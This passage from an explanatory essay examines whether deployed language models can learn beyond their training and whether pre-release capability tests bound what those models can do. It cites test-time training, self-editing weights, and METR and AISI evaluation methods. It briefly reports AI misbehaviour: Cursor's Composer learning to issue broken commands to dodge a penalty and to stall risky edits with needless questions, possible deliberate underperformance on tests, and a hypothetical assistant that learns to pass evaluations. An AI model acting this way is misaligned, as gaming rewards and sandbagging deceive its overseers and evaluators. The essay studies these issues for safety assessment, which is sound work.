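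Other critics ask whether in-context learning approximates Bayesian learning, in which case a long enough prompt might replace training. Byrnes takes no position on how good the approximation is, because he thinks a truly new science would lie far outside the model's hypothesis space either way. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers that learned tasks absent from their training data, but only tasks of the same general kind.

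Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The closest tests used models trained on text from before 1931, but those models were too weak for the results to be conclusive. Some critics add that AI research might not need new concepts on that scale, because its basic ideas are already in the training data.

### Notes that outlast a conversation

Most deployed models can do more than think within one prompt. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) describes how chatbots that seem to remember a user usually store information from earlier chats in a separate database and look it up there, while their weights stay frozen. The article compares such a chatbot to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

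A very long context window could hold far more of a model's experience. Epoch AI estimates that an agent recording its work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, would fill a million-token window in about half an hour. A ten-billion-token window would last about eight months. If words alone were enough, a year of a person's reading and thinking at work would take only about 35 million tokens. Epoch AI acknowledges that much practical skill is hard to put into words, and that models can become incoherent well before their windows are full.

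Written notes weaken the argument's second premise, that training fixed in advance how probable the system considers each hypothesis. If the lamp watcher discovers the lift rule on Monday and writes it down, it starts Tuesday with that rule as its leading hypothesis, even if training had given the rule odds of one in a million. Over many sessions, notes could matter more than the prior from training, although the weights still determine how the model reads them.

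Byrnes objects that stored facts are useless to a reader who lacks the concepts. A person from 30,000 BC with a database of a thousand modern textbooks couldn't start designing a laser scanner. This is a good objection to giving a model someone else's science, but it is weaker against notes that a model builds up gradually, because each note can use ideas the model could already handle when it wrote them. The bigger problem may be the quality of the notes. In the SkillsBench experiment, agents did worse with instructions they had written for themselves than with none.

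### Programs and experiments

Tools also weaken the second premise, because they let a system use hypotheses that its weights could never handle directly. The lamp watcher couldn't find ten relevant sensors among a thousand by guessing, but a short algebra program could find them. An agent with a computer can also write the kind of code that Byrnes says real learning requires. It can collect data, train a separate neural network by gradient descent, and use the network's predictions. The agent's own weights stay frozen, but the whole system then contains a part that learned after deployment.

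Experiments affect the third step, that deliberation improves a world model only within limits set by training. The data-processing inequality limits a reasoner only while no new data come in. If the watcher can call the lift, it can choose ten minutes at random and check whether the lamp turns green in exactly the minutes when the lift passes. If the lamp were random, with red and green equally likely, all ten minutes would match about once in a thousand tries. Thinking about the earlier flashes could not provide this evidence.

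The first premise, that a reasoner can select only hypotheses it can represent, still holds when a system keeps notes, runs experiments or updates its weights. The watcher has to suspect the lift, or search through the sensors systematically, before it can run the right test. Its prior also affects which experiments it tries. Leike and Hutter's agent, for example, never pressed the right-hand button because it was nearly sure this would be a disaster.

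### Turning a document into weights

Newer methods change the weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) builds on context distillation, in which one copy of a model answers questions with a document in its prompt, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without the document. Training the second copy separately for each document is slow, taking more than 100 seconds per passage on SQuAD, a reading test with short passages.

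Doc-to-LoRA trains another network, with 309 million parameters, to predict the result of that process. The network reads a document once and outputs a small correction to the model's weights:

W′ = W + αBA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and B and A are long, thin matrices. If W is 2,000 by 2,000, it has four million entries. If B and A are eight entries wide on their short side, as in Charakorn and colleagues' work, they have only 32,000 entries in total.

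A separate network can update a language model's weights with the contents of a text in less than a second. After such an update, a model with two billion parameters answered SQuAD questions without seeing the passage, and its score was 82.5 percent of what it achieved with the passage in its prompt. In another test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in a long text. It was nearly perfect on texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, which is five times the length of its context window. The network that wrote the updates had trained only on texts of at most 256 tokens.

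This supports the critics' claim that what a model learns from a prompt can be written into its weights. But Doc-to-LoRA aims to reproduce the answers the same model gives with the document in its prompt, so if the model misunderstands a linear algebra textbook, Doc-to-LoRA will store the misunderstanding. A student overcomes this by reading chapter two with a brain that chapter one has changed. Doc-to-LoRA processed the sections of a long document separately, so what it learned from one section couldn't help it read the next.

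Training also shaped how Doc-to-LoRA learns, because Charakorn and colleagues trained the correction-writing network on 20 million texts. A defender of the four-step argument could say that training used to fix the weights and now fixes how documents change the model. Byrnes doesn't regard Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning.

### Training on one problem while solving it

Documents give a model what other people have worked out. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method meant to let a model learn from its own attempts at an unsolved problem. The method runs reinforcement learning on that one problem. In each of 50 rounds, the open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 candidate solutions, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts a small set of added weights. The method then returns the best of the 25,600 candidates.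 A run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score R the advantage

e^(βR) / average(e^(βR)) − 1,

leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average gives them advantages of −1, 0 and 1. With β = 3, the formula gives about −0.99, −0.86 and 1.85, so training discourages the middling attempt almost as strongly as the worst one. TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes along.

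The method also keeps an archive of earlier solutions and asks the model to improve on promising ones. It chooses among them with a rule similar to AlphaZero's. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the archive and the training separately on a competition to write a fast program for graphics chips. The table shows the running time of the best program in microseconds:

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on the archive |
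|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained on the problem | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Only the combination of training and the archive, a form of written memory, beat the best human program, which took 1,371 microseconds. The archive accounts for most of the improvement, and training without it brought almost none. Each result comes from a single run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

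TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 on a problem Erdős posed in 1955 about splitting a run of whole numbers into two halves. The frozen model also beat the previous bound, reaching 0.380906 with the same number of independent attempts. TTT-Discover set no record on a second chip-programming task or on one of the two other inequalities it tried.

TTT-Discover changes the model's weights, as Byrnes requires, and it found solutions that the frozen model missed on the same budget. It is weaker evidence of new concepts, because the competition's organisers said the winning program used much the same strategy as the best human ones and executed it better. The method also needs scores that show partial progress because, like GRPO, it learns nothing when every attempt scores zero.

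*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a variant that uses less compute. It trains only a small model to suggest high-level changes, while a larger model writes the solutions.

### A model that edits itself

People chose the procedure that changes the weights in Doc-to-LoRA and TTT-Discover, but Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let the model decide how to change its own. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python workspace that blocked gradient descent. The model could examine its internal signals, write new values into its weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the result.

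The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The unedited model often got stuck and ran out of tokens, in one case after repeating the same sentence 549 times. The edit made such failures rarer, which is a long way from learning a new science. Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 couldn't make even this kind of improvement, and the one with 9 billion parameters lowered its own accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

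The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that an AI model submitted three edits to its own weights in eight sessions and withdrew the rest. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. If an edited model made the edits in the next session, its reasoning could start to change the limits set by training. Fan and colleagues haven't shown this yet, and they want a person to approve every model that edits itself.

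### How much deployed systems learn from use

Few widely used language models learned from use in 2026. *Nested Learning*, by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, compares language models to people with amnesia who remember the distant past and the present moment but can't form new memories. It proposes a design in which some parts of the network update quickly and others slowly. The publication Transformer reports that the version they tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and that Behrouz doubted it would be enough. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described language models as normally trained once and then frozen.

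The coding tool Cursor is an exception because it retrains its deployed models on users' reactions. Its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit, handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted or rejected. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. By March 2026, Cursor was also retraining Composer, its larger coding agent, in this way and could release a new version every five hours.

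Some narrower systems also keep learning. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of data from Bosch, where the model had to learn new product types as they arrived without forgetting the old ones. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with other methods. For language models, Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a system from Georgia Tech that turns reports of new events into practice questions and trains a model on them. After this training, Gemma 3 correctly answered 79 percent of questions about invented future events, compared with 54 percent for a rival method. For exact figures, looking them up in a database still worked better than training the model on them.

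### Who runs the training, and on what data?

Once a system's weights change after release, an outer optimiser is again modifying the system, so the second premise, about what training fixed, holds only until the next update. A defender could keep the argument true by counting every update as more training, but the argument would no longer describe a limit that existed on the day of release.

It then matters who controls the updates. Cursor runs them for Composer, anyone with a scored problem and a few hundred dollars can run TTT-Discover, and in Fan and colleagues' experiment the model made the changes itself. The data matter just as much. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's findings, when Composer was trained on real use, its edits survived 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. But Composer also learned to issue broken commands, because these let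 it avoid a penalty, and to put off risky edits by asking users unnecessary questions.

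## Do tests before release limit what a deployed model can do?

Cursor can change Composer several times a day, but most deployed language models run on frozen weights. For these models, the argument's fourth step looks quite strong: tests made after training show the limit of what a deployed model can do. Suppose a developer freezes a model, spends two months testing it for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers, and then releases the same weights. Everything the model works out for its users will come from those weights and from what it reads. If deliberation can draw only on what training put in the weights, then thorough testers have already seen the most that anyone could get out of the model.

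But the first three steps imply only that a limit exists, and testers still have to find it. The lamp watcher that wrote 40-character programs had a fixed limit from the start, because it could only try the roughly 10^59 programs on its list. Someone who observed it for an hour would see it try 3.6 trillion of them and learn almost nothing about the rest.

A developer who wants to treat test results as a limit has to assume that:

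1. the deployed model has the same weights as the model in the tests;
2. nobody will give it more attempts, more computing power or better tools than the testers did;
3. the testers brought out the best performance it was capable of;
4. it will not receive important information that it lacked during the tests.

### One success in 10,000 tries

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 10,000 tries. Testers who run it 1,000 times have about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of seeing it succeed at least once, so they will probably report that the model can't do the task. In a million runs after release, the model will succeed about 100 times.

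The table shows how little a clean test record rules out. The middle column gives the highest success rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence.

| Test runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 percent | 30 |

Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 feat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paid about $10 on average for each long run on its hacking tasks, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $300,000 for a single task.

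Testers can estimate how often a model will complete a rare feat without seeing it succeed from start to finish. If the feat takes four steps and the model manages each one 10 percent of the time, it will complete all four about once in 10,000 tries. Testers who start the model at each step separately will see about ten successes in every hundred runs, and they can multiply the four rates to estimate the rate of complete success. AISI uses partial progress in a similar way in The Last Ones, a simulated network that a model has to attack in 32 steps. This method requires testers to know the steps in advance, and a model may find a route that skips them.

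The million deployed runs also count only if they are attempts at the feat, and most people use a model for other things. As with pass@k, a rare success is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A hacker knows at once when an attack has worked, although thousands of failed attempts may alert the victim first. Someone with 10,000 untested designs for a new material would have to make and test them to find the good one.

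### More tokens for each attempt

Users can also let a model work for longer on a single attempt than the testers did. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five sets of problems. When a model's text grew too long, it replaced the older parts with a summary, and it could submit new answers after its first. In half of the attempts, the models learned whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain over the usual limit:

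| Problems | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

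The gains in the software tests were small partly because the usual limits were already high. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from 71 hacking exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so none of these scores shows the most a model could do.

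In tests for dangerous abilities, the token limit can determine whether a model looks safe. In AISI's March 2026 results, about 8 percent of the hacking tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. Testers who stopped at 2 million would have missed most of what that model could do.

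Testers can also measure a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks it completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models could handle hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so testers who set a limit of 10 million would have seen every model fail.

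A low token limit stops the longest tasks first. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. These figures come from hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely, but they suggest that testers can't learn whether a model can do a week's work by giving it only enough tokens for an hour's work. A limit that is generous today may become too low even if the model doesn't change, because the price of tokens keeps falling.

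*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger token budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of attack exercises, but did not meaningfully improve scores on a test of defending computer systems. AISI thinks extra computing power is most useful where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The 20-step solution was also far easier to find with a check at every step.

A model may not have reached its limit even when more tokens bring no gain. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the full token budget among ten attempts instead of using it all for one long attempt, the share of questions on which at least one attempt reached a set score rose from 50 to 78 percent. A user would still have to pick out the best answer.

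A test may be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models have begun to exceed the limits of AISI's hacking tests.

### How hard testers have to try

A model's score also depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71 percent of them in a single attempt and all of them in several. GPT-5.4 improved similarly in the programming language Brainfuck once it could run code.

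How much effort is enough? METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published guidelines on this in 2024. Testers first give the model good tools and some basic fine-tuning, then watch it work on a set of practice tasks and sort its failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, faulty software may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse for ethical reasons that a little fine-tuning would remove.
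- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

The testers try to fix all three kinds of failure on the practice tasks before starting the real test. If a spurious failure occurs on the real test, they either fix it and continue or count the attempt as a success. They let real failures stand. They can treat tradeoffs either way if they made a reasonable effort to fix them on the practice tasks. The final score is meant to show what someone could get from the model with moderate effort, without the testers having to make all of that effort themselves.

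Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 test tasks, and 15 of its 80 failures are spurious. With those 15 counted as successes, its score is 35. METR also expects testers to allow for later improvements. If they project that better elicitation could add 15 points, the model would reach 50, which is still below the 60 that the developer, in this example, considers dangerous. METR expects testers to declare that any safety margin they have calculated is large enough. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

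A margin of this size would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5 to 71 percent. METR's procedure might have caught much of that rise beforehand, because it requires good tools from the start. But METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used the procedure for a full evaluation. METR suggests checking the declarations afterwards, by asking another team to improve on the score or by comparing the projection with what the model later achieves. Without such checks, the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

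Anthropic acknowledges that a model might also underperform on purpose, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that tests can establish only lower bounds on a model's ability. If a model breaks into a system during a test, it can certainly do at least that much. If it fails, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, and there is no principled way to tell when they have.

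Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. To show that criminals could not use a model for some purpose, testers only have to be better than the criminals at getting it to perform. Testers can have real advantages, such as a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, and they may be no match for a well-funded state in any case. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable standard for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

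Barnett and Thiergart are right that failure in a test never proves inability. But people rarely have proof of what a person or a machine can't do, and they still learn from failures. If skilled testers with good tools and large budgets fail thousands of times to get a model to do something, it becomes less likely that the model can do it, provided that the test resembles the danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score on one set of questions predicts scores on similar questions, but they object that real attacks don't come from a standard set.

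*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) takes this further by listing the assumptions behind a conclusion that a model is safe. For an existing model, the conclusion depends on testers having thought of every way it could cause harm and having brought out its full abilities. It also depends on the test tasks being ones that any model able to do the dangerous thing could do. That last condition would have failed for Brainfuck, because a test of writing the language by hand would have missed what the best agents could do by generating it with Python.

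Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and have outside experts review them. Forecasts about future models would need further assumptions, for instance that warning signs appear well before dangerous abilities do. Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so this last demand would immediately halt much work. A regulator could adopt the rest of the proposal without that demand. Readers could then at least learn from the published assumptions whether a reassuring result came from 2 million tokens per attempt or 50 million.

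### Information the testers didn't have

Thorough elicitation can't make up for information that nobody gave the model. The agents in the SkillsBench experiment did much better with instructions written by people, so anyone who tested them without those instructions would have underestimated what they could do.

Testers can try to give a model whatever a user might give it, but they can't include ideas that don't exist yet. For example, when Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, its prompt couldn't have included the related technique that OpenAI announced in October, when the successful attempt began.

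The same difficulty arises with dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may have some of the skills a harmful task requires and be able to learn the missing ones from its prompt. They think this is hard to predict from tests of the separate skills. The word-grid experiments support this view, because a few solved examples helped models use a map they had already formed.

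Notes have a similar effect. An agent that keeps notes on its work may start its hundredth session with methods it lacked in its first, so a test of a fresh copy measures only what the agent could do at the start.

### How test results expire

The assumption that the tested and deployed models have the same weights is the easiest to check, since a developer can compare two files. It still fails when people treat different versions of a model as the same. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues report that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Results for the earlier version would therefore have understated what the later one could do.

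If a model learns while people use it, its weights can drift from those the testers examined, even without a new release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software and knows little about exploiting security flaws. It then learns about them from users who are security researchers and discuss such flaws for good reasons. Other users, most of them honest, object when it refuses a request, so it learns that giving in usually satisfies people and gradually refuses less. Nobody has attacked CodeBot, but after six months the test results no longer describe it accurately.

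The article suggests several remedies. Regulators could require new tests whenever a model has changed by more than a set amount since it was last tested, and developers could log what it learns. Evaluators could also state how long they expect their results to remain valid. None of these methods is ready, partly because nobody has a good way to measure how much a model has changed. A model that learns from its interactions will also learn from constant testing, and may simply get better at passing the tests.

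The article, published in January 2026, described continual learning in leading models as still some way off. Two months later, Cursor could release a new version of Composer every five hours. At that rate, a week of testing could span more than 30 versions. Because each update is a separate release, Cursor could test every one, but only with tests that take a few hours.

Test results for a frozen model can become outdated before the developer's next update, contrary to what the article claims. This happens when tokens get cheaper, someone writes better scaffolding, or a useful new method is published. The article distinguishes a change in weights from a change in a memory that only looks up stored text, because people can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove what a model has learned. This distinction matters for repairing a system, but either kind of change can give it an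 ability it lacked during the tests.

### Why a lack of ability still counts

Poor results can still be useful evidence. Suppose a catastrophe would require months of skilled work without a serious mistake, and a model with a generous budget keeps failing at tasks that take a person two days. Even if better tools let it complete tasks several times as long, it would still fall short. The wider this gap, the less the conclusion that the model couldn't cause the catastrophe depends on perfect elicitation.

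Safety assessments rely heavily on this reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in its models is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Its first claim in support is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR researchers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They gave limited ability as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. But they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on the company's internal version of the report.

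Telling whether a model has crossed a particular threshold is harder than telling whether it is far from causing a catastrophe. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already passed the threshold Anthropic had chosen as an early warning.

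The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also gets weaker with each generation of models. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that leading models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it notes that two newer models have since done much better than that trend. If a developer's safety case depends on a model being far below some dangerous level of ability, the developer needs to know how quickly the model's successors are approaching that level.

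### A limit with conditions attached

A narrower version of the fourth step is correct. Suppose testers have a model attempt a task 3,000 times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, a fixed set of tools, and all relevant documents published before July 1. If the model never succeeds, they can be 95 percent confident that its success rate at that task under those conditions is below one in 1,000.

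This limit is useful if the developer can keep the same conditions after release. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cap the tokens for each task, restrict the tools, and block accounts that keep attempting the same dangerous task. If it allows no more than 100 attempts in total, the chance of any success is below 10 percent. Once other people have the weights, they can ignore the cap, add tools and fine-tune the model, so the developer can no longer rely on the limit.

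Some assessments already come with such conditions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers four weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in an earlier pilot that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. A scope like this can save a developer from repeating every test after a minor update, but it depends on a further assumption about which changes are minor.

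A limit measured before release no longer applies if the model gets new weights, a larger budget or better tools, or if someone tries a version of the task that the testers didn't. A developer that controls how people use the model can track all of these changes. New information is harder to track, because a paper published next month could raise the model's success rate even if its weights, tools and budget stay the same.
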